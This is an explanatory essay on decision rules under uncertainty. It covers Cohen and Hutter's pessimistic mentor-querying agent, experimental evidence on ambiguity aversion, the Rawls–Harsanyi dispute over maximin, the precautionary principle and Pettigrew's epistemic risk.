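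Cohen and Hutter assume that the real environment and the mentor's real policy are both on the agent's lists, and that the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive amount. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, or worse by as small a margin as one likes, and the probability of asking approaches zero. These results hold for every β between 0 and 1.

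The agent doesn't simply copy the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between "heads", which gives a reward of 1, and "tails", which gives 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

The safety result concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event E, we can imagine an environment that matches the real one until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Nothing the agent has seen can be evidence against this environment, because it differs from the real one only after E. If β is high enough, the agent keeps this environment in its set, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. It can avoid E this way even if nobody has described E to it or recognised E as bad.

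More precisely, the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w),

where *w* is the agent's initial probability for the real environment, and *c* is the initial probability of the imaginary one divided by *w*. The list of environments must be rich enough to include the imaginary one, so a computer must be able to recognise E within certain limits of time and memory. If *w* is 1 per cent and *c* is 1/1000, a guarantee of 99 per cent requires β to be within one ten-millionth of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with a much higher probability for the real environment. If this raised *w* to 1/2, β could be as far as one part in 200,000 from 1.

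The guarantee applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent that won't cause the first disaster of some kind also won't make a comparable discovery unless the mentor does so first. The mentor can still cause E, so the guarantee protects people from a catastrophe only if the mentor would never cause it.

Cohen and Hutter's agent also takes too much computation to run unless its list of environments is very simple. They don't say how long it takes to catch up with the mentor, and they knew of no upper limit on that time for general environments. They report that Vanessa Kosoy had proved a regret bound in 2019 for a narrower case, where there can be traps and the agent has an expert mentor and a finite list of models, one of them true.

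## Do people judge by best and worst cases?

People who make the usual choices when betting on Ellsberg's urn are avoiding unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity. Those choices show little about the rule a person follows, because even a slight extra weight on the worst case produces them. Experimenters therefore try to measure how strongly people avoid ambiguity.

Suppose a bag contains coloured chips in unknown proportions, and a participant wins a prize if she draws a given colour. The experimenter also offers her the same prize with a known probability, and finds the probability at which she likes both bets equally, called the probability equivalent of the bag. Her attitude to risk doesn't affect it, since both bets have the same prize.

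If she considers every mixture of colours possible, the rules predict these probability equivalents:

| | Two colours | Three colours | Ten colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimist | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hurwicz rule, weight *x* on the best case | *x* | *x* | *x* |
| Averager, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 |

Adding colours makes no difference under the rules that look only at extremes, but it lowers the averager's value.

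### Adding a third colour

Hayashi and Wada (2022), in *Comparative risk and ambiguity aversion*, compared two and three colours with about 280 students at three Japanese universities, for a prize of 2,000 yen. The mean probability equivalent was 0.40 with two colours and 0.30 with three. If the students had applied the Hurwicz rule to every possible mixture, no student's probability equivalent should have changed, whatever weight each student used, so the result counts against that rule. The students weren't averaging with equal weights either, since their mean with two colours was well below 0.5.

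The mild pessimist from the discussion of Ellsberg's urn fits better. She gives some weight to her best estimate and the rest to the lowest expected utility. If her best estimate is equal numbers of each colour, her value with three colours should be two thirds of her value with two. For 119 of the students, the contents of the box were determined by a dice game resembling snakes and ladders, whose odds were too complicated for anyone to work out. Their mean values were 0.44 with two colours and 0.29 with three, almost exactly the predicted ratio. Both correspond to a weight of 12 or 13 per cent on the worst case.

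The experimenters told the other students nothing about how they had filled the box. These students' means were 0.38 and 0.30, a fall too small to fit the same rule. Their lower value with two colours may reflect suspicion, since an experimenter could fill a box to avoid paying prizes. But the groups may have differed in other ways, because all the students in the dice group attended Keio University, while most of the others attended the other two universities.

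In an earlier experiment, Hayashi and Wada (2010), in *Choice with imprecise information*, gave participants explicit sets of possible probabilities. Choices depended on more than the best and worst probabilities in each set, which is evidence against both maximin and the Hurwicz rule.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, looked for the probability of a red ball at which people were indifferent between Ellsberg's bets. An averager who considers black and yellow equally likely is indifferent between "red" and "black", and between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", when a third of the balls are red. A pessimist who admits every mixture of black and yellow is indifferent at zero for the first pair and one half for the second. Contrary to the experimenters' expectations, treating black and yellow as equally likely (the Laplace rule) predicted behaviour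 substantially better than maximin or the Hurwicz rule, and ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. The result is striking because Binmore had rejected the Laplace rule as a principle of rational choice. But in Ellsberg's urn, a Hurwicz agent who weights the best and worst cases equally is indifferent at the same points as the averager, so these bets don't distinguish between them.

### Unlikely prizes and possible losses

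In their review *Ambiguity attitudes*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015) found mixed evidence about what causes ambiguity aversion and whether it predicts behaviour outside the laboratory. The experiments they surveyed suggest that people tend to avoid unknown odds when they have a moderate chance of winning or a small chance of losing, and to prefer unknown odds when they have a small chance of winning or a moderate chance of losing.

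Few experiments had covered all four cases, and none had used the same procedure and payments throughout. *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann, 2015), a working paper later published as *Ambiguity aversion is not universal* (2018), did both with 501 participants. Each started with €20 and took part in only one version of the experiment. The unknown bag held 100 chips in up to two or up to ten colours. Participants picked a colour before they knew what it was for, so the experimenters couldn't rig the bag against them.

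Each participant first chose between the unknown bag and one with a known 50 or 10 per cent chance, depending on the number of colours. A list of nine further choices then measured the probability equivalent. For a loss, a high probability equivalent indicates aversion, because the participant would accept a larger known chance of losing to avoid the unknown bag. About 70 people took part in each version:

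| | Chose the unknown bag | Median probability equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Win €20, two colours | 38.9% | 0.48 |
| Lose €20, two colours | 47.9% | 0.53 |
| Win €20, ten colours | 57.7% | 0.12 |
| Lose €20, ten colours | 63.0% | 0.09 |

Only the bet that most resembles Ellsberg's produced the usual aversion to ambiguity. All four medians are as close to 0.5 or 0.1 as the list allowed, which is what an averager with equal weights would give. To give the same medians using the Hurwicz rule over every possible mixture, participants would have to weight the best case at about 0.48 for both two-colour bets, 0.12 for the ten-colour prize and 0.91 for the ten-colour loss.

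Between 63 and 78 per cent of participants in these four versions gave answers consistent with no preference between known and unknown odds, though some may have had a weak one. Kocher and colleagues found the fourfold pattern among the rest. The median was 0.43 with two colours and 0.15 with ten, for both gains and losses.

The design of the lists could have produced these figures. The two-colour list contained five probabilities below 0.5 and three above, while the ten-colour list contained three below 0.1 and five above. Haphazard answers would therefore tend to fall below 0.5 with two colours and above 0.1 with ten. Kocher and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, because the same people showed the pattern in their direct choices between two bags. But they had selected these people by their answers to the list, and in the ten-colour loss version only 28 per cent of them chose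 the unknown bag, compared with 63 per cent of all participants.

Other participants could either win or lose €10. When the chances were even, 34 per cent chose the unknown bag. When they had a 10 per cent chance of winning and would otherwise lose, 67 per cent chose it.

In *Off the charts* (2018), L'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues studied almost 3,000 students in 30 countries. They found ambiguity aversion for gains everywhere, but much weaker aversion for losses. This difference is hard to reconcile with a fixed weight on the worst case, since a pessimist has as much reason to avoid unknown odds of a loss as unknown odds of a prize.

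### Fifty portfolios

In *Estimating ambiguity aversion in a portfolio choice experiment*, Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2014) collected enough choices to estimate each person's weights separately. Their 154 participants, students and staff at Berkeley, each decided 50 times how to divide a budget among three accounts. The computer then picked one account, and only the tokens in that account counted. Participants knew that one account had a 1/3 probability of being picked, and that the other two had unknown probabilities adding up to 2/3. Token prices in the three accounts changed from one decision to the next. At the end, the computer selected one of the 50 decisions and paid participants $0.50 for each token that counted.

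Someone who puts the same number of tokens in both unknown accounts has a known 2/3 chance of receiving that number, so the ambiguity disappears. A pessimist does this whenever the two prices are similar. After excluding portfolios that extreme risk aversion or indifference to risk could explain, Ahn and colleagues found that participants split their tokens nearly equally between the unknown accounts in 32 per cent of cases. The figures were 26 and 28 per cent for the other two pairs of accounts, each of which included the account with known odds.

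Ahn and colleagues then estimated how much weight each person gave the worse of the two unknown accounts. The median was 0.506, where 0.5 means weighting both accounts equally. They classed 24.7 per cent of participants as ambiguity averse and 9.7 per cent as ambiguity seeking, and couldn't reject equal weighting for the other 65.6 per cent. Nobody had a weight of 1, which would mean judging entirely by the worst case.

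Some participants also tended to put equal amounts in the account with known odds and one with unknown odds, which ambiguity aversion doesn't explain. In a second analysis, Ahn and colleagues added a measure of how far each person overweights low payoffs even when the odds are known. The share who were ambiguity averse fell to 10.4 per cent, and the share who were ambiguity seeking to 2.6 per cent. Much of what looked like dislike of unknown odds may therefore have been caution about low payoffs.

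These percentages also depend on how the analysis treats mistakes. Ahn and colleagues allow for errors, so someone with a mild aversion and inconsistent choices may count as an averager. As they point out, Yoram Halevy made no such allowance in a 2007 experiment, and classed only 28 of 142 participants as neutral towards ambiguity.

### Why an estimated weight is hard to interpret

Ahn and colleagues found that no participant judged entirely by the worst case over all the probabilities the instructions allowed. A participant could still have been a pure pessimist, because they may have had a smaller set of probabilities in mind.

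Suppose she thinks the probability of each unknown account could be anything from 1/3 − d to 1/3 + d, and gives weight *x* to the best case. She then chooses as if the worse of the two accounts had probability

1/3 + d(1 − 2x).

A mild pessimist who considers every probability from 0 to 2/3 possible and gives the best case a weight of 0.25 gets 1/2, and so does a pure pessimist who considers only probabilities from 1/6 to 1/2 possible. They choose the same portfolio at any prices, so we couldn't tell them apart even from thousands of decisions in this experiment. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge the problem and attribute it to the theories rather than to their data.

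The same difficulty arises with the students in Hayashi and Wada's dice group. With two colours, a weight of about 12 per cent on the worst possible mixture is equivalent to pure pessimism about a probability between 0.44 and 0.56. Their experiment therefore rejects the hypothesis that the students judged by the worst of all possible mixtures, but not that they judged by the worst in a smaller set they chose themselves.

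Some patterns of choice rule out pure pessimism or pure optimism, whatever set the person has in mind. With ten colours, the lowest probabilities that a pessimist admits for each colour can't add up to more than 1. Someone who consistently gives every colour a probability equivalent of 0.15 has a total of 1.5, so she can't be a pure pessimist. Similarly, an optimist's highest probabilities must add up to at least 1, so someone who gives both colours in a two-colour bag a value of 0.43, for a total of 0.86, can't be a pure optimist.

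But the exact weight can remain uncertain even when these tests rule out the extremes. Suppose two farmers bet on the weather:

| | Range for each kind of year | Weight on the best case | Value of a bet on one kind | Value of a bet on either of two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First farmer | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second farmer | 0.15 to 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Neither farmer is a pure pessimist, because a pure pessimist would value a bet on two kinds of year at 0.6 or more, the combined value of the two separate bets. But we can't tell from their bets on the weather which farmer gives the best case more weight.

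Researchers can estimate the weight if they make an assumption about the set. For example, they might assume that a person starts with one probability distribution, *p*, and admits every distribution that combines it with any other in the proportions 1 − w to w. A bet on event E with a prize worth 1 then has the value

(1 − w) × p(E) + wx.

The width of the set, *w*, determines how strongly the value responds to changes in probability. Researchers can estimate *w* by comparing bets on more and less likely events, and then work out *x*. This assumption would rule out the second farmer's set.

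Colours in a bag are convenient because people usually have no reason to consider one more likely than another. This isn't true of natural events, so someone who is reluctant to bet on one may just think it unlikely. In *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events*, Baillon, Huang and colleagues (2018) developed two measures that correct for people's beliefs even when the researcher doesn't know them. One is for aversion to ambiguity, and the other is for insensitivity, meaning how little a person's willingness to bet responds to differences in likelihood. They found that time pressure made people more insensitive but not more averse, and concluded that people in a hurry perceive more ambiguity. In the formula, this would mean a larger *w* (a wider set of probabilities) but no more pessimism.

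### Pessimists who choose like averagers

A person's probabilities may be optimistic or pessimistic even if their choices fit expected utility perfectly. *Optimism and Pessimism with Expected Utility* (Dillenberger, Postlewaite and Rozen, 2016) describes someone betting on which part of Ghana will have more rain. He gives the north a probability of 0.5 when both results pay $100. Because he believes that luck is against him, he lowers that probability to 0.4 when the payment for the north rises to $1,000, and to 0.2 when it rises to $10,000. The paper proves that a person can think this way and still satisfy all of Savage's axioms. Maximin is a different kind of pessimism, which violates those axioms.

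For example, suppose a farmer can take a contract worth 10 in a wet year and 4 otherwise. An ordinary averager who gives a wet year a probability of 1/2 values it at 7. Another farmer measures utility by the squares of these numbers, so the outcomes are worth 100 and 16 to her, but she gives a wet year a probability of only 0.39. The contract is then worth 49 to her, the same as a guaranteed 7. If the payoff in a wet year rises from 10 to 16, she lowers the probability to 0.35, and both farmers value the contract the same as a guaranteed 10. She can always adjust her probabilities to make the same choices about the weather as the averager. An optimist who uses square roots, and gives a wet year a probability of 0.56 in the original contract, also makes the same choices.

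Lotteries with known odds can distinguish the farmers if each values outcomes the same way in lotteries as in the weather contract. A fair coin toss between 10 and 4 is worth (100 + 16)/2 = 58 to the pessimistic farmer, about as much as a guaranteed 7.6. She therefore prefers the coin toss to the weather contract, while the ordinary averager is indifferent between them.

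## When is it reasonable to judge by the best or the worst case?

Hardly anyone in these experiments judged purely by the worst case, but that doesn't settle whether people ever should. The arguments for doing so rely on special features of a situation, such as an enemy, a debt that must be paid or an irreparable loss.

### An opponent who picks the world

Suppose a rival controls the water upstream and can give the farmer a wet, normal or dry year. He sees what she has planted and wants her to earn as little as possible. If she plants rice or wheat, he will give her a dry year, and she will earn 0 from rice or 3 from wheat. He can't affect the 4 she gets from leasing, so she should lease.

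An averager who knew about the rival would lease too, since she would expect a dry year if she planted anything. The rival is therefore a reason to lease, but not a reason to judge by the worst case. If he only wants water for his own fields, and leaves her with a normal year whatever she does, wheat pays 7, and a farmer who leases because she assumes malice earns 3 less than she could have.

The rarity of bad worlds is reassuring only if no opponent is searching for them. A long fence with one small gap will probably hold wandering sheep overnight, but it won't stop a thief who walks along it looking for the gap.

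### Guarantees and ruin

The lease pays 4 in every compatible world, so the farmer can promise that amount to a creditor who disagrees with her about the weather. Wheat's average of 5 means little to him unless he shares her probabilities. Cryptographers look for similar guarantees. They assume that someone intercepts every message, though this is rarely true, because a method that keeps messages private under that assumption also works when nobody is listening.

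But this argument supports getting a large enough guarantee, which needn't be the largest available. If the farmer owes 3, wheat and the lease both guarantee that she can pay, so she has no reason to give up wheat's higher average. If she owes 5, no option guarantees that she can pay, but wheat would cover the debt in a wet or normal year and the lease never would. A pessimist who cares only about paying the debt is indifferent between them, because she could default either way. A pessimist who still ranks options by their lowest yield chooses the lease and is certain to default.

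Irreversible ruin is a stronger reason for caution, but averagers take it into account too. They count the loss of all later income, as the example of the machine that could wreck everything showed. Repeated exposure to the risk makes them more cautious still. A 1 per cent chance of ruin each year leaves only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. If the yearly chance is one in a million, the chance of surviving the century is 99.99 per cent, and an averager might accept the risk for a modest gain. A pessimist would refuse it at any probability above zero, and even at zero if she still counted ruin as possible.

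### Rawls's three conditions

The best-known defence of worst-case judgement comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971; revised edition 1999), Rawls imagines people choosing the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, wealth or place in it. He argues that they would choose equal basic liberties, fair equality of opportunity and the difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off.

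Someone would also choose these principles, Rawls notes, if his enemy were going to assign him his place in society. But Rawls doesn't want the people behind the veil to believe in such an enemy, because they shouldn't reason from false premises. He also denies that maximin is a good general guide to choice under uncertainty. He borrows from the economist William Fellner three conditions that make it plausible:

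1. The agent has reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
2. It cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options could have outcomes that it could hardly accept.

Consider a town that may build a dyke. With the dyke, the town gets 95 whether or not a flood comes. Without it, the town saves the cost and gets 100 if there is no flood, but 0 if there is one. A pessimistic town builds the dyke, while an averaging town builds it only if the probability of a flood is above 5 per cent. If the dyke were so expensive that building it left the town with 60, the averaging town would build only if that probability were above 40 per cent.

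The small gain and the grave loss therefore provide much of the case for pessimism, because they lower the probability of a flood at which an averager would agree with the pessimist. Distrust of the estimates matters when they could fall on either side of 5 per cent. Rawls later gave this distrust a minor role, but it can't be dispensed with entirely. If the town knew that the chance of a flood was one in a million, going without the dyke would be worth 99.9999 on average, and building it would waste money. Only a town that cared nothing for the extra 5 should build however unlikely a flood is. Building would then be at least as good in every world, so dominance would already be reason enough to build.

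Rawls also attacks an argument for averaging. The economist Francis Edgeworth thought that self-interested people would agree to maximise utility in each political decision, because gains and losses would even out for everyone over time. Rawls replies that they even out only over many small, independent decisions. A decision such as removing tariffs on imported food may permanently change the relative positions of landowners and industrial workers. This reply weakens Edgeworth's argument in such cases, but an averager can defend her rule without appealing to the long run.

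### Harsanyi's objection

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi had proposed a different way to choose behind a veil of ignorance. His agent assumes an equal chance of being anyone in a society and maximises expected utility, so it picks the society with the highest average utility. Suppose one society has three positions worth 4, 5 and 6, and another has positions worth 3, 9 and 12. A maximin agent picks the first because its worst position is better, while Harsanyi's agent picks the second because it averages 8 instead of 5.

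*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) uses a choice between two jobs as its main example. Someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or fly to Chicago for an excellent one. The plane might crash, so maximin requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. If death is worth 0, the poor job 90 and the excellent job 100, an averager flies if the chance of a crash is below 10 per cent.

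Harsanyi traces the problem to maximin's violation of continuity, which lets a possibility control the choice no matter how small its probability becomes. He adds that a person who followed maximin could never cross a street. But his job example assumes, as he acknowledges, that the person can't die in New York. If a car could kill her there, both jobs have the same worst case and maximin doesn't favour either. Similarly, maximin gives a person who could die at home no reason to avoid crossing the street. With a realistic set of worlds, the problem with maximin is often that it can't decide between the options, rather than that it is too cautious.

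Harsanyi also claims that a pessimist can't avoid using probabilities, because her behaviour amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one or nearly one. The earlier bet on a coin of unknown bias is a counterexample, because the pessimist declines it but an averager would not, whatever probability she gave to heads.

His claim is much better when applied to Rawls. Behind the veil, we can describe the worlds by the agent's rank: in one she is the worst-off person, in another the second-worst-off, and so on. Every society then has its lowest payoff in the same world, so a pessimist chooses exactly as if she were certain to be the worst-off person. Harsanyi sees no justification for such a belief. Rawls can answer that she doesn't hold it, but he still has to explain why she should act as if she did. He intends his three conditions to provide that explanation.

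### Rawls's reply

Rawls objects that nothing behind the veil supports equal probabilities either. He requires probabilities to have a basis in particular facts, especially when people must justify a fundamental choice to their descendants. Harsanyi replies that descendants who are not the worst off could complain that their ancestors gave the worst off undue priority. He also defends equal probabilities without appealing to evidence, arguing that they give everyone's interests the same weight. This moral reason may suit a choice of social principles, but it wouldn't help the farmer, who is weighing possible weather rather than people's interests.

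Harsanyi also offers a counterexample to the difference principle. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months of life. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although the other patient would benefit far more.

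In 1974 Rawls replied that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle" that applies to a society's basic institutions and not to a doctor's choice between patients. Harsanyi thought this reply inept, because a government must also decide whether to direct medical resources to the patients who would benefit most or to the sickest. He asked how many people a choice would have to affect before different moral principles applied. The challenge is fair if Rawls meant only the number of people, but *A Theory of Justice* gives another reason for treating basic institutions separately. They shape people's prospects from the start, and their effects don't even out.

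In the same reply, *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls the maximin criterion of fairness and the maximin rule for uncertain choices "two very different things" and says his reasons for the criterion don't depend on the rule. If so, the flight to Chicago counts only against the decision rule, and the antibiotic case counts only against the difference principle. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler 2018) similarly traces the disagreement to different moral ideals. On this reading, Rawls models autonomy and reciprocity, while Harsanyi models impersonality, and no result in decision theory could decide between them.

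In practice the two positions are sometimes close. Rawls accepts that people behind the veil might be so averse to risk that the principle of average utility, with utility measured by their choices between lotteries, would nearly coincide with the difference principle. Harsanyi recommends maximin as an approximation when studying taxes, where it requires less information about how people value money. If a maximin analysis gives a top tax rate of 50 per cent, he would infer that the best rate is at most 50 per cent, and probably a little lower.

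### The precautionary principle

Policymakers face a version of Rawls's problem when an activity might be catastrophic and the science is unsettled. International treaties since the 1980s have often appealed to the precautionary principle. Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* describes the principle as requiring measures against a possible health or environmental catastrophe even if scientists haven't fully established what would cause it.

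Precaution without limits has the same fault as maximin. Suppose the town can pay for its dyke only by closing its hospital, and an epidemic without a hospital would be as bad as a flood without a dyke. Precaution then counts against building the dyke and also against not building it.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner uses Rawls's conditions to limit when it is reasonable to judge by the worst case. His principle applies when decision makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up by being cautious, and could otherwise face unacceptable outcomes. The threats must also be realistic. The principle therefore doesn't apply to many of Harsanyi's examples. For instance, the traveller cares a great deal about the excellent job in Chicago and has good statistics on plane crashes.

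*There is no core to precaution* disputes that Gardiner's principle captures our intuitions about the central environmental cases, and argues that no single decision rule can capture precaution. Instead, it describes a collection of precautionary practices in navigation that can't be ranked from weak to strong. A ship's crew can slow down or keep a better lookout without first deciding which disaster would be worst.

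Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that a precise version of the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. Boyer-Kassem rejects three of his premises. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025) returns to Peterson's argument and gives maximin, minimax regret and some versions of the Hurwicz rule as examples of conservative choice rules. These rules make different trade-offs, so an inconsistency in one formulation of precaution wouldn't refute them all.

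### A penny against a million pounds

In Schwarz's plastic-bag example, a pessimist turns down the chance of a million pounds because she would lose a penny if the bag contained the red tetrahedron. An averager who values money in proportion to its amount would refuse only if she thought the tetrahedron's probability was above 99.999999 per cent.

Rawls's conditions don't support the refusal, because the person cares about a million pounds and can easily accept losing a penny. The example therefore refutes maximin as a general rule, but not its use when Rawls's conditions hold.

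Replacing maximin with minimax regret gives the sensible answer here, because an agent who refuses could miss out on a million pounds, while one who accepts risks only a penny. But for the same reason, the rule also accepts the reverse deal, which pays a million pounds in the absurd case that the tetrahedron is there and costs a penny otherwise. An averager would accept that deal only if she gave the tetrahedron a probability above about one in a hundred million.

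Rawls discusses a series of similar choices. One option pays 0 or n, depending on the circumstances, and the other pays 1/n or 1. Maximin favours the second for every n. When n is 1,000, it favours an option that pays 0.001 or 1 over one that pays 0 or 1,000. An averager would make that choice only if the better circumstances had a probability below about one in a million. Rawls concedes that following maximin becomes irrational at some point in the series, but says that the difference principle isn't meant for such abstract possibilities, because natural facts and the other principles of justice prevent real societies from facing them.

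### Who decides which worlds are far-fetched?

The pessimist could reply to Schwarz in a similar way, by leaving the tetrahedron out of her set of worlds. This would be legitimate if her theory ruled it out. But no law of nature prevents someone from putting a tetrahedron in a bag, and she has observed nothing that excludes it. She wants to ignore it because it is so unlikely.

In that case she already uses something like a probability. A cut-off can also make the decision depend on how finely the possible worlds are divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes proposals to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes, to handle gambles with unbounded prizes. Suppose the town ignores any world with a probability below 1 per cent. A flood this year has a probability of 6 per cent, so the town takes it into account. If the town instead considers each month separately,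 a flood in any given month has a probability of half a per cent, and the town ignores all twelve.

Harsanyi's objection about continuity also applies at the cut-off. A small drop in a flood's plausibility can take it from counting in full to not counting at all. Ranking worlds by plausibility avoids numbers, but it still requires a judgement about which worlds are less believable and where to set the cut-off.

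Another approach is to ask what kind of evidence supports a possibility. Hopster, who applies the precautionary principle to climate policy, notes that scholars seem to agree that precaution requires a realistic possibility of harm and not a "far-fetched fantasy". A town might require a known mechanism, such as snowmelt raising a river. It could then exclude the tetrahedron without estimating its probability. But it would also exclude any danger whose mechanism nobody has discovered yet, which is a problem because the precautionary principle is meant for cases where the science is unsettled.

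Schwarz argues in *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk* that a rational agent must give little credence to sceptical scenarios, such as witnesses generally lying or familiar patterns suddenly stopping, but he doubts that there is a unique, precise answer to how little. If he is right, people can agree that a world is far-fetched and still reasonably disagree about whether it is far-fetched enough to ignore.

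The pessimist can handle the plastic bag better with a set of priors. Suppose she allows the tetrahedron any probability up to 1 per cent. The deal is then worth about £990,000 at worst, and she accepts. She doesn't have to decide whether the tetrahedron is "possible enough", because her answer would be the same if she raised the limit to 50 per cent. This brings probabilities back, but only as upper limits, so she can remain cautious while still using what she knows.

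### When only the best outcome is worth having

Fewer people defend judging by the best case, but the reverse of Rawls's conditions favours it. Suppose the farmer will lose her land unless she earns 10 this year, and she does not care how much she earns if it is less than that. Only rice in a wet year would earn enough. The optimist plants rice, while the pessimist is indifferent because any option could lose her the land.

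Here too an averager makes the same choice, as long as a wet year has any positive probability, because rice is at least as good as the alternatives in every world and better in a wet one. The optimist's rule works poorly if there is another way to succeed. Suppose the farmer could instead plant a rare flower that pays 10 only if a collector visits the village. The optimist ranks the flower equal to rice, however unlikely the visit, while an averager picks whichever crop is more likely to succeed.

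Optimism can also help a decision maker explore, as in the repeated choices between machines. This justifies optimism only if the decision maker can recover from a disappointment and try something else.

### Choosing a first set of credences

Most objections to deciding without probabilities assume that the agent could have used them. This assumption is harder to defend when the agent is choosing its initial credences, its degrees of belief before it has any evidence. It can't choose the credences with the highest expected accuracy, since it would already need credences to calculate the expectation.

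Pettigrew wants to use a rule like Hurwicz's for this choice. He takes his inspiration from the philosopher William James, who wrote in 1896, "We must know the truth; and we must avoid error". Babic (2025) explains in a review of Pettigrew's book, *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, that these aims compete. Someone who believes nothing avoids every error but learns no truths.

Choosing a credence involves a similar trade-off between the best and worst cases. Suppose an agent has credence *c* that it will rain. One common measure of inaccuracy is (1 − *c*)² if it rains and *c*² if it doesn't. Setting *c* to 0.5 minimizes the worst-case inaccuracy, which is then 0.25 whether or not it rains. Setting *c* to 0 or 1 lowers the best-case inaccuracy to 0 but raises the worst-case inaccuracy to 1, the maximum.

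Now give the best case a weight of *x* and the worst case a weight of 1 − x. If *c* is at least 0.5, the agent should minimise

x(1 − c)² + (1 − x)c² = c² − 2xc + x.

For *x* above 0.5, the minimum is at *c* = *x*. An agent with *x* = 0.8 can choose a credence of 0.8 in rain or, by symmetry, 0.2. An agent with *x* at or below 0.5 chooses 0.5.

Pettigrew now thinks that looking only at the best and the worst case is too restrictive. In *Epistemic risk and permissive rationality (part I)* (2020), he uses a generalised Hurwicz rule that also gives weights to the second-best case, the third-best and so on. Since different attitudes to risk are permissible, so are different weights, different initial credences and different later conclusions from the same evidence.

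When this measure is extended to three worlds, a farmer with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can assign them as credences to wet, normal and dry years in any order. If she gives 0.5 to a wet year and 0.2 to a dry one, rice averages 6.2 and wheat 5.2, so she plants rice. If she swaps those two credences, rice averages 3.2, wheat 4.6 and the lease 4, so she plants wheat. Her attitude to risk determines the three weights but not which year gets which weight.

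A pessimist about accuracy guards against error by giving every world the same credence, and this symmetry is a serious weakness because it stops her from learning from experience. Schwarz raises worries about the proposal in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, and argues in his follow-up that rational initial credences must favour some possibilities over others. If the pessimist's worlds are all the possible sequences of black and non-black ravens, then after seeing a thousand black ravens, her credence that the next one is black is still 0.5, because equally many sequences continue either way.

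### Where the averager's probabilities come from

The averager shares this problem. Savage's axioms require her to have probabilities but don't determine which ones. The Laplace rule makes them equal, but as Gustafsson's theorem showed, the result then depends on how she divides up the worlds. Evidence often helps, but two people who start with different credences can still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

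Harsanyi thinks a decision maker can't avoid assigning a probability to each outcome. Suppose she can choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If she picks the first, he infers that she gives the candidate at least a one-half probability of winning. But she may have picked one of two bets she couldn't compare. If she allows any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, she still can't compare the bets when the second prize rises to $101. An averager who was indifferent at first would now choose the second bet.

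DiGiovanni's case for indeterminate estimates, which started the recent debate about unawareness, relies on this possibility. He combines sets of probabilities with maximality.

One example from that debate is whether to support a pause in AI development. Suppose someone puts the probability that a pause would reduce the risk of human extinction between 0.45 and 0.65. For simplicity, let support be worth 1 if a pause would reduce the risk and −1 if it would not, opposition the reverse, and doing nothing 0. Support then has an expected value between −0.1 and 0.3, and opposition between −0.3 and 0.1. Maximality permits all three options, because none is better than another at every probability in the range. A pessimist does nothing, an optimist supports the pause, and an averager whose best estimate is 0.55 also supports it.

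Critics object that maximality uses only the ends of the range. It treats the range from 0.45 to 0.65 the same as a set containing just those two numbers, although most of the range favours the pause. This resembles the complaint that Hurwicz's rules ignore everything between the best and the worst case. A defender can reply that "most of the range" counts in favour of the pause only if the probabilities in it should get roughly equal weight. Someone who could justify such weights could use them to average the probabilities, and would not need a range.

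The ends of the range also need a justification. If the lower end were 0.51 instead of 0.45, maximality would require support for the pause, but at 0.49 it would permit all three choices. The defender of indeterminate probabilities criticises the averager for letting her choice depend on a difference between 0.49 and 0.51 that her evidence can't settle, but in a case like this the defender's verdict depends on the same difference.
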